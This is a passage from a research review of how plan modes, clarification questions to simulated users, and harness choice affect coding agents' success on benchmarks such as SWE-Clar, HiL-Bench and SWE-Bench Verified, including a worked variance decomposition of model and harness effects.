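A model's own plan may add little partly because it often describes what the model would have done anyway. *The Default Trap* (2026) makes the related point that removing a plan can't make much difference when the plan agrees with the agent's likely default. In the paper's experiments, a single sentence stating a priority could shift agents' behaviour by 87 to 100 points in the retail and airline settings. Agents evidently respond to a plan that contains something new, but in plan mode the model has to think of the new content itself.

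*DCAS* (2026) describes a design that could separate the two problems in TiGanEval. The same model repairs an issue with no plan, with its own plan of at most eight steps, or with a plan written by a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5. If Luna succeeded on TiGanEval with a stronger model's plan but not with its own, the problem would be in writing the plan. However, the stronger model's plan might just restate the full specification, and Luna already completes 61% of the tasks when given that specification.

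Checking work afterwards may catch some problems that planning misses. In a separate part of their study, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's own model review the last few messages of each finished conversation and reject work that looked incomplete. It caught 83 of 137 failures and wrongly rejected 16 of 92 successes, at a cost of less than one cent per run. The reviewer did not repair anything, and it saw the dialogue but not the database. Still, this shows that models can recognise some failures they did not avoid. In TiGanEval, however, agents often left a violation uncorrected even after a replay had displayed it.

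### Which parts of a plan go missing

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, measured what a model's own plans lack, using 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects. With the help of GPT-5.4, they compared each original request with the developers' eventual solution and listed the requirements that the request had left implicit, 4.5 per task on average. They also wrote a reference plan for each task, and two of them reviewed every list and plan.

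One request concerns OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool that was stripping spaces from the ends of fields when it imported tab-separated files. An agent could fix this by changing how the program handles spaces in every kind of import, but the implicit requirement is that comma-separated imports keep working as before.

Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each, and the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.6-Sol read each failed run and identified the earliest stage that had gone wrong. Depending on the combination of agent and model, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed a requirement. Planning was the earliest stage to go wrong in 5.5% to 17.8% of runs, and coding in 7.4% to 37.4%. On a sample of 50 failed runs, GPT-5.6-Sol's attribution matched the human one in 46.

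These figures come from requests that real users wrote, and they support Liu and colleagues' view that inference is a major bottleneck. The bottleneck is probably smaller than the figures indicate, though. A run that misses a requirement and also contains a coding error counts only as a missed requirement, so better inference would not have made every run in that group succeed. The lists also come from developers' finished solutions, which include some choices that nothing in the project determined beforehand.

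The same judge also checked how much of each reference plan appeared anywhere in the agent's run. The table gives averages over the six models, in percent.

| Agent | Where to make the change | How to implement it | Constraints to respect | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7 | 64.5 | 41.6 | 32.8 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 28.5 |
| OpenCode | 43.8 | 31.1 | 24.8 | 33.0 |

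All three agents show the same order of coverage, from highest for finding the place to edit to lowest for constraints, such as "leave the other imports alone" or "charge each order once". This fits the account of TiGanEval's planning agents, which wrote plans for only part of the task. But the three agents ran without a separate planning phase, so the figures don't show what one would have changed.

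OpenCode had by far the lowest coverage but solved slightly more tasks than Claude Code. Either agents often respect constraints without mentioning them, or the judge gives less credit to runs where the agent explains less. In both cases, a more complete written plan does not necessarily mean better work.

### Whether agents follow the plan

A complete plan helps only if the agent follows it, which is also when an incomplete plan does the most harm. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), a different group from TiGanEval's, studied 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with four older models. The researchers supplied general workflows as the plans. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

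Their compliance measure combines the share of planned phases that occur ($C$), the share that first occur in the right order ($O$), and a penalty for adding other kinds of phase ($F$):

$$PC = (C \times O \times F)^{1/3}.$$

An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits skips two of the four phases. It gets $C = 0.5$, $O = 0.5$ and $F = 1$, which gives a compliance of about 0.63.

The four models varied widely in how closely they followed the plan. Devstral-small went through nearly all the phases in order, while GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the issue looked easy. All four solved fewer issues without the plan, and even DeepSeek-R1, which followed it least, did substantially worse. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps raised success for all four.

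A poor plan could do more damage than no plan, which is the result most relevant to TiGanEval. GPT-5 mini, for instance, did only slightly worse when the researchers removed the whole plan but much worse when they removed only the validation phase. Much of DeepSeek-R1's decline came from malformed tool calls, which have little to do with strategy. It sent them on 349 of the 497 issues after the researchers removed the reproduction phase. But GPT-5 mini's losses are consistent with the idea that an agent does worse when it treats an incomplete plan as the whole job.

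TiGanEval's agents were in a similar position, except that they had written the incomplete plan themselves. They regained all their tools after calling write_plan, and only the prompt required them to follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement from one in which the harness makes the run follow the declared structure. Stricter enforcement or regular reminders would help if agents were drifting from good plans, but if the plan omits a requirement, they would make it harder for the agent to act on something it notices later.

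Compliance also doesn't measure whether the agent has understood the task. An agent working on the retry module could find the checkout code, reproduce the timeout, add the module and confirm that a timed-out payment now goes through on the second attempt. It would score a perfect 1 for compliance even though the shop would still charge customers twice.

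## Whether asking the user supplies what the model fails to infer

An agent that overlooks a requirement in the project can still learn of it by asking the user. Plan modes encourage agents to ask, but how much asking helps depends mostly on whether the user knows the answer.

### Who holds the missing requirement

Sometimes the user knows the requirement but left it out. The shop owner in the checkout example may want the checkout to give up after three attempts, and the project may contain no sign of this. The model could learn it by asking one question.

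Sometimes the user can't supply a requirement because only the project's records show it. An owner who has never read the request logs won't know whether timed-out payments ever go through, so the agent still has to read the logs. The simulated owner in TiGanEval also lacks the answers, which limited how much asking questions could achieve in TiGanEval's plan mode.

The user may also be mistaken. An owner who thinks a timeout means a failed payment will say it is safe to charge the card again. Asking then leaves the agent worse off, because the user has confirmed a false belief. The cases can overlap. In the checkout example, the owner is mistaken and the truth is in the logs.

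Even a mistaken owner would correctly say no if the agent instead asked whether a customer should ever pay twice for one order. But to ask this, the model must already have identified the risk of a double charge, which is the hard part.

Even when the user knows the answer, the model has to notice that a requirement is missing, ask a question that covers it, and use the answer correctly. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the model meets $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the missing requirements.

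### An early test of the three steps

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these steps separately in *Ambig-SWE*. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified as a vague summary, without most of its code snippets and error messages. A coding agent then worked in one of three settings. In Full, it received the original issue. In Hidden, it received only the summary. In Interaction, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, that had the original issue.

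All six models resolved significantly more issues with interaction than without it, with a relative gain of up to 74%, but significantly fewer than when they were given the original issue. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 89% as many issues as it did with the original issue, while Llama 3.1 70B resolved only 54% as many.

In this experiment the prompt required the models to ask questions, because they otherwise hardly ever did. The 74% therefore shows how much asking helps when the harness requires it, but it is weak evidence about whether a model would have recognized the need to ask.

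Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a complete issue or a summary that left out details, and let them decide whether to ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 81%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it. Llama 3.1 70B asked too often, and when encouraged, it asked about more than 90% of even the complete issues. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, distinguishing summaries from complete issues 89% of the time under the most insistent prompt.

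These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date. The division into noticing, asking and using still helps in interpreting newer results.

### Noticing that something is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half software tasks and half SQL database queries, in which only the user has the missing information. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts per task. One query, for instance, has to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agent has a tool for questioning a simulated human, and it must resolve every gap to pass a task.

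The table gives the share of tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts and the share of gaps it resolved by asking.

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, with questions | SQL gaps resolved | Software, full information | Software, with questions | Software gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
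| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The drops look so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could solve with full information but almost never without asking. The low share of gaps resolved is more informative, because a user with all the answers was available throughout and the agents mostly made little use of them. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

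*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. One problem asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean $(A+B)^2$ or $A^2+B$. Across six models, those better at programming were not reliably better at clarification, and clarification got much worse as the number of ambiguities in a problem rose. Extra reasoning made the code correct more often but barely helped the models spot ambiguities, which makes it less likely that a planning phase helps just by letting the model reason for longer.

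A scaffold can improve the questions a model asks, though. *CONTRA* (2026) describes one that first looks broadly for possible questions and then filters out those that aren't needed. With the same limit of five questions, it beat three other methods on ClarifyCodeBench for all four models tested, including Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume, which leaves the decision to ask to the model and often misses necessary questions. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model. These results measure only the quality of the questions, which need not lead to better software.

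*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler scaffold, a prompt that has the model rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open and requires it to ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. This helps a model that notices missing information but tends to proceed without asking, though a model that doesn't notice will give a low rating and still proceed.

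### From answers to working software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that questions can lead to finished work. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request, questions a simulated client with no set limit, and then builds the software without further contact. It completes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. Of nine models, GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, at 67%, and GLM-5.3 Flash the fewest, at 39%.

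For two models, the paper also reports performance when the model asked no questions and when it was given the complete requirements. The last column shows how much of the gap asking questions closed, using the same measure as the plan-mode experiment.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
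| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Luna could also ask questions in TiGanEval's plan mode, where its Success stayed at 3.1%. The tasks differ in many ways, but the most obvious reason for the contrast with SWE-Clar is that TiGanEval's owner, unlike SWE-Clar's client, doesn't have the answers.

SWE-Clar probably overstates how much a typical question helps. The tests run the software through an agreed interface, with particular commands, inputs and outputs. An agent that never asks the client anything may have to guess some of these details, and could fail a test over a field name even if it understood the business. The prompt also tells agents to clarify such details before they start, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

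In the study, the largest loss of requirements came from questions that the agents never asked, or asked too narrowly. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agent described it correctly 82% to 94% of the time. When an agent described a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time. Agents could still infer some of the requirements that the client hadn't fully explained from the files, which is why they did better overall than these shares suggest.

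In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), more of the shortfall arose after the user had answered the agents' questions. Agents had to rebuild 480 open-source projects from short, vague requests and could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 drew out more of the hidden requirements than Opus did (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer test cases.

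On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues pasted every available answer into the request before work began, so the agent had nothing to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than when given a single coherent specification. Answers scattered over a conversation are evidently harder to work from than a document.

Examples that the agent could run helped much more. GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of cases when it had to ask for sample inputs and outputs, and 61.8% when the same samples were in its workspace as test files. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to immediate feedback. But part of it may come from having more information, because the files give the agent every sample, not just those it asks for.

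### Writing the requirements down

A clarification step often ends in a document, and the document itself may help. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* with ReqClarifyBench, a set of 341 games, small apps and websites. The initial requests average only 13 tokens, while the full requirements documents average 193 separate requirements. Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol built the software from the request alone, from a document Sol wrote by itself, or from a document Sol wrote after questioning a simulated user.

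| Source of tasks | Request alone | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameCraft-Bench (games) | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| MiniAppBench (small apps) | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| WebGen-Bench (websites) | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

In the middle column, writing the requirements down first raised Sol's score on all three sets, even though Sol received no new information. This result favors planning scaffolds, but TiGanEval's plan mode did not raise Success for any of its models.

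The difference probably depends on what the user left out. Someone who asks for a game in a dozen words leaves out much that most games have in common. A model can fill that in from general knowledge once it has to write a list, but it can't work out how one company numbers its discrepancy records. For apps and websites, questions then added more than the document had, but for games they added less.

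Models that asked better questions did not necessarily write better documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions uncovered at least one requirement 33% of the time, against 20% for Sol's, but Sol's documents matched the true requirements about twice as well. Sol may have benefited from also playing the simulated user, but it also wrote the best documents when models asked no questions.

### The harness around the questions

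Chen and colleagues found that models asked more productive questions in Claude Code and Codex than without a coding harness, but then wrote worse requirements documents from the answers. With an expert user, the harness reduced the documents' match to the true requirements by 15.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

A comparison by Peng and colleagues of Claude Code with the open-source harness OpenHands, on the 50 smaller projects, shows a similar split.

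| Model | Cases passed, Claude Code | Cases passed, OpenHands | Requirements drawn out, Claude Code | Requirements drawn out, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 31.5% | 73.2% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.2% | 42.7% | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 23.6% | 60.8% | 55.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4% | 28.4% | 63.8% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 28.6% | 58.0% | 62.2% |
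| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 48.1% | 43.0% |

Every model passed fewer cases in OpenHands, and GPT-5.5 lost 21.8 points, falling from first place to second. Yet four of the six models got more requirements from the user there. A harness that improves results on a test of questioning may therefore lead to worse software.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, found an even larger difference in the questioning itself. They made 2,250 ambiguous versions of short programming problems and measured how many missing details each agent recovered from a scripted user. With the same model, GPT-5, the Aider harness recovered 40% of the details and the Codex harness recovered 75%. The problems were small and self-contained, and the models date from 2025, but the result makes it risky to attribute an agent's questioning to its model alone.

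### When to ask

An agent can ask too early, because most gaps become visible only when it looks at the data. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description and the question tool, with no access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

A model can also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful an answer was at different points in long tasks. An answer about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while an answer about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that put off a question of any kind past the midpoint did worse than agents that never asked.

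SWE-Clar directly tests whether a separate phase for questions helps. In one version, the agent had to finish asking before it wrote any code. In the other, it could ask before or during coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of tasks in the first version and 26% in the second, while GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13%. Agents in the second version could also have asked everything at the start, but evidently didn't make good use of that option. Li and colleagues suggest that answers arriving partway through coding made the agents confuse old assumptions with new ones.

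These results favour the order that a plan mode imposes of investigating, then asking, then building. They are probably the strongest evidence for the design, since here separating the phases itself raised success by more than 20 points. They apply only if the user has the answers, and they come from two of the weaker models in the study.

### Simulated users

Nearly all these results come from tests in which a program plays the user. *ClarifyGPT* (2023), an early system for clarifying code requests, was first tested with ten human participants. Its developers used simulated answers for larger tests because human participants were expensive and their results were hard to reproduce. Each later benchmark has its own rules for what the simulated user knows.

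| Benchmark | What the simulated user has | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | The original issue and the files to change | From the issue, or says it doesn't have the information |
| HiL-Bench | The answers to the task's three to five gaps | With the answer, or with "irrelevant question" |
| SWE-Clar | The complete requirements | Within the scope of the question, after a second model has checked the reply |
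| ReqClarifyBench | The complete requirements document | As an expert, a vague user or one who changes their mind |
| ICAE-Bench | Prepared answers and sample cases | With up to three matching points, or a fixed fallback |
| ClarEval | A script of answers | With the scripted answer to the topic raised |

All six users have the answers, so these benchmarks come close to measuring the most that questions could achieve, while TiGanEval comes close to measuring the least. Someone who read only the first kind of study could conclude that asking recovers over half of what is missing, and someone who read only the second could conclude that it recovers almost nothing. Neither would be a fair estimate for ordinary users.

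How much an agent learns by asking depends on the user's manner as well as their knowledge. Chen and colleagues based three user characters on types of user in the SWE-chat logs and gave all three the same document. Averaged over six models, 45% of questions to the expert uncovered a requirement, compared with 18% for the vague user and 21% for the user who changed their mind. A benchmark with only expert users would make the same agents look more than twice as good at asking questions as a benchmark with only one of the other types.

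The result can also depend on which model plays the user. When Peng and colleagues changed only that model, GLM-5.1 passed 27.4%, 37.4% or 40.7% of cases. This spread is larger than the gap between several of the coding models they compared. GLM-5.1 scored lowest with the user model that revealed the most requirements, and it isn't clear why.

The simulated users are also probably more accurate than real ones. SWE-Clar's simulated client had the complete requirements in its prompt, yet the supervising model sent back 561 of its 4,418 replies for revision. About 300 of those drafts were wrong (7% of all replies). Revision reduced that number to about 58, but real clients have no supervisor to correct their replies before they send them.

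### The cost of a question

A question takes the user's time, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. It is worth asking if

$$pL > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer changes the work, $L$ is the cost of getting that point wrong, and $c$ is the cost of the interruption. If an interruption costs five minutes and one question in ten changes anything, asking pays off when a mistake would cost more than 50 minutes. A double charge easily meets that standard, while the wording of a log message doesn't. To apply the rule, the model must estimate $p$, which again requires it to notice what might be missing.

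Current agents waste many questions. In HiL-Bench, only 26% to 57% of them addressed a real gap. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents with the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of questions that address a gap) and recall $R$ (the share of gaps resolved):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%.

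Efficiency scores can also reward an agent for giving up. One ClarifyCodeBench measure favours necessary questions asked early, but an agent that asks one of three necessary questions and then stops gets full marks on it. Fang and colleagues add a second measure that penalises stopping too soon. ClarEval averages the turns an agent needs to recover a detail, but only over the details it recovers. Aider therefore looks slightly quicker than Codex, at 1.58 turns against 1.68, although it recovered about half as much.

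Allowing more questions eventually stops helping. In ICAE-Bench, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of cases with a limit of 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The extra questions drew out more requirements but also more fallback replies.

### What a question can replace

When the user knows the requirement, a good question can fully replace the model's inference. A harness can also take over the decision to ask, with a compulsory prompt or a separate phase, but it is less good at supplying the specific question. SWE-Clar's agents could ask unlimited questions, yet at least 46% of the missing requirements were never fully revealed. Training models to ask better questions is one possible remedy.

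When the answer is in the project, asking mostly means that the user does the search instead of the model. Ambig-SWE's simulated user could say which files needed changing, although an agent can find this in the code. The weaker models relied more on this help. Deepseek-v2 resolved 13% of the issues where it obtained file locations and 5% of the others, while Qwen 3 Coder did no better with file locations than without them. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. A user might point the agent to the right log file, but the agent would still have to read and understand it.

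There is very little evidence on whether asking helps when the user is mistaken. In HiL-Bench, 22% of the gaps are contradictions, such as a query about northern California schools that names southern ones. Asking resolves these because the simulated human knows which version is right. Unlike the shop's owner, none of the six simulated users starts with a false belief about how the system works.

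With such a user, an agent would do better to present its evidence than to ask for facts. It could report that most timed-out payments in the log went through, and ask whether the checkout should look for an existing charge before trying again. The owner could then correct the mistake and approve a different solution from the one they requested. But the agent would have to find those charges in the log before asking.

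## How to separate the harness's contribution from the model's

A benchmark score comes from a model working in a particular harness, but leaderboards often list it under the model's name alone. If a company releases a new model with a new harness and the pair scores higher than the old one, the gain could come from the model, the harness or the fit between them. Similarly, a model's score in plan mode doesn't show how it would have done without planning, or how planning would affect another model.

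### Splitting a score into its parts

To separate these influences, researchers can run every model in every harness several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this for agents that carry out medical tasks. They write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far a model's average over all harnesses is above or below $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is how far a harness's average over all models is above or below $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is how much higher or lower a model-harness pair scores on average than $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$. Run noise $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between one run's score and the pair's average.

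Squaring each part and adding up the squares over all runs gives four sums of squares. If every pair has the same number of runs, these add up exactly to the total variation $SS_T$. Wang and colleagues define the harness share as

$$\frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T},$$

where $SS_H$ comes from the harness effects and $SS_{MH}$ from the interaction. The interaction depends just as much on the model, so including it here is a choice.

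Here is a made-up example with two models, two harnesses and no run noise.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Average | 55 | 66 | 60.5 |

The model effects are −10.5 and +10.5, and the harness effects are −5.5 and +5.5. Those effects alone predict a score of $60.5 - 10.5 - 5.5 = 44.5$ for model A in harness 1. It actually scores 40, so the interaction there is −4.5, and in the other three cells it is also 4.5 in one direction or the other. The sums of squares are

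$$SS_M = 4 \times 10.5^2 = 441, \quad SS_H = 4 \times 5.5^2 = 121, \quad SS_{MH} = 4 \times 4.5^2 = 81.$$

The harness share is therefore $202/643$, or about 31%. It doesn't show that harness 2 adds 20 points to model A's score but only 2 to model B's, which is what a user would most want to know. If harness 2 were harness 1 with a plan mode added, the plan mode would be worth turning on for model A and could be ignored for model B.

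The harness share also depends on which models the study includes. Suppose model C, which scores 50 and 52, replaces model B. The harness still adds 20 points to one model and 2 to the other, so $SS_H$ and $SS_{MH}$ stay at 121 and 81. But the two models now differ by only one point on average, so $SS_M$ drops to 1 and the harness share rises to over 99%.

### A quarter of the variation in medical tasks

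Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 tasks of four kinds. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for another 12% and run noise for 18%. The harness and the interaction together therefore made up about a quarter, but this share varied a lot with the kind of task, reaching 40% when agents had to find facts in long patient histories. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run noise made up 40%.

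No harness was best for every model, and most leads were small. The best harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type.

The harnesses mainly affected whether the agent gave an answer, and had less effect on how good the answer was. On the two kinds of task where this could be measured, the same model's answer rate varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Similarly, planning led Fan and colleagues' smallest model to make more edits, but not better ones.

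The effect of planning also depended on the model. When Wang and colleagues switched planning off in a harness they had built for the purpose, GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks fell by 18 points, while Qwen3.6-35B's did not fall.

### Studies that find large effects

One of the largest differences comes from changing how the harness submits the model's work. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1 on 350 real GitHub issues in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The model resolved 19.3% of the issues with a minimal adapter, which required it to write its change as a patch, a text format in which one wrong line number can make the whole change unusable. It resolved 71.2% with the full adapter, which let it edit the files directly and left the test software to produce the patch.

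The result with the minimal adapter is weak evidence of how well GLM 5.1 can fix bugs, because 69.1% of the patches failed to apply. Among those that did apply, the success rate was about 62%, not far below the full adapter's result.

Zheng and colleagues then gave every harness a full adapter and ran each pairing three times. The table shows the average percentage of issues resolved. It leaves out a seventh harness because an automatic process had tuned it on the same tasks.

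| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 |

The best and worst harnesses are 24.3 points apart for Qwen and 10.2 points apart for each of the other two models. Applying the decomposition to these averages gives a harness share of about 25%, close to the figure for medical tasks. Without GenericAgent, the share falls below 9%, so most of it comes from that one harness, which was also by far the cheapest to run with every model.

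In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are about equally good. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, with two runs per pairing. The minimal harness had no retries, context compression or checks. The improved one added retries and compression, and the full one also had the model check each step and could return to an earlier state.

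| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models, and the harness share works out at about 97%. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose these models for their close scores on a coding leaderboard so, as with models A and C, the ratio is large partly because the models are similar. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points are more useful than the ratio.

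They also report that changing the harness reversed the two models' ranking in six of nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one run in 200.

The same paper cites even larger swings from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on many benchmarks. On a 50-task version of SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a generalist harness. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini by nearly 48 points. Each 34-point drop is 17 tasks, too many to be noise. But SWE-agent was built for software issues, so the comparison is between a specialised tool and a general one.

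A much weaker result comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. Changing only the harness moved a model's score by up to 0.267 and sometimes changed the models' ranking. But each pairing of model and harness was tested on 15 tasks, with one attempt per task, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

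### Studies that find small effects

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, covering eight models and 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran three times in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and three times in its own company's harness. After adjustment for the difficulty of each benchmark, the range across models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the range of 0.087 across harnesses.

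This ratio has the opposite bias to Zhang, Xu and colleagues' 7.8, because the models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. The study also ran each company's harness only with that company's models, so it has no pairings such as GPT-5.4 in Claude Code. It gives each harness a single overall effect, so a harness that helped some models and hurt others could appear to make no difference.

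Shi and colleagues noticed one difference that bears on planning. Terminus-2 takes the agent through a fixed sequence of planning, executing and finishing, with no built-in step for checking and correcting the work, which made it more vulnerable on tasks that needed repeated refinement. TiGanEval's plan mode follows a similar sequence, but its agents can validate their edits before delivering them.

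On 80 private tasks, Arjmandi found average differences close to zero between each model's native harness and a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. But the 95% intervals are wide, running from 10 points worse in the native harness to 7.5 points better for Opus, and from 4.4 points worse to 6.9 points better for GPT-5.5.

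The average for Opus may also combine two opposite effects. The native harness was 9 points worse on 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three open-source harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks, one run each. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses using the same model, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Despite their similar pass rates, the harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands more often submitted work that failed the tests, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

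Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the same model in the same harness more than once, a control that most such comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

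They also ran four of the models on 445 of the remaining tasks, where a rerun was again useful. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was significant in that run alone ($p = 0.024$). Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han did find harness effects, but in particular pairings of harness and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. The deficit with Qwen probably arose because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed.

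### Why the results disagree

The most extreme differences appear when a harness prevents good work from counting, as with the patches that didn't apply, or when it does the work itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues give an example of the second case from their own benchmark, where an agent collects records from an unreliable data service. The standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5 submitted identical, fully correct data. When the models had to handle these steps themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0. The harness fully substituted for the abilities the weaker models lacked, but only for problems that its designers had foreseen.

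Among harnesses that do their basic job, scores usually differ by less than about 10 points, and weaker models seem more sensitive to the choice of harness. Qwen 3.6-flash had both the lowest scores and the widest spread in Zheng and colleagues' table, while Claude Opus 5.5 varied by only about 2 points between Liu and Han's harnesses. But the relationship is loose, since Qwen3.6-35B was the weakest of the four models on Liu and Han's larger task set and still varied by less than 5 points.

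The tasks matter too, because a harness feature makes a difference only when it is needed. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared an ordinary configuration with one that shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent got stuck. The second configuration did better in all three comparisons with a small context window, but the two were close on two of three benchmarks when the window was large.

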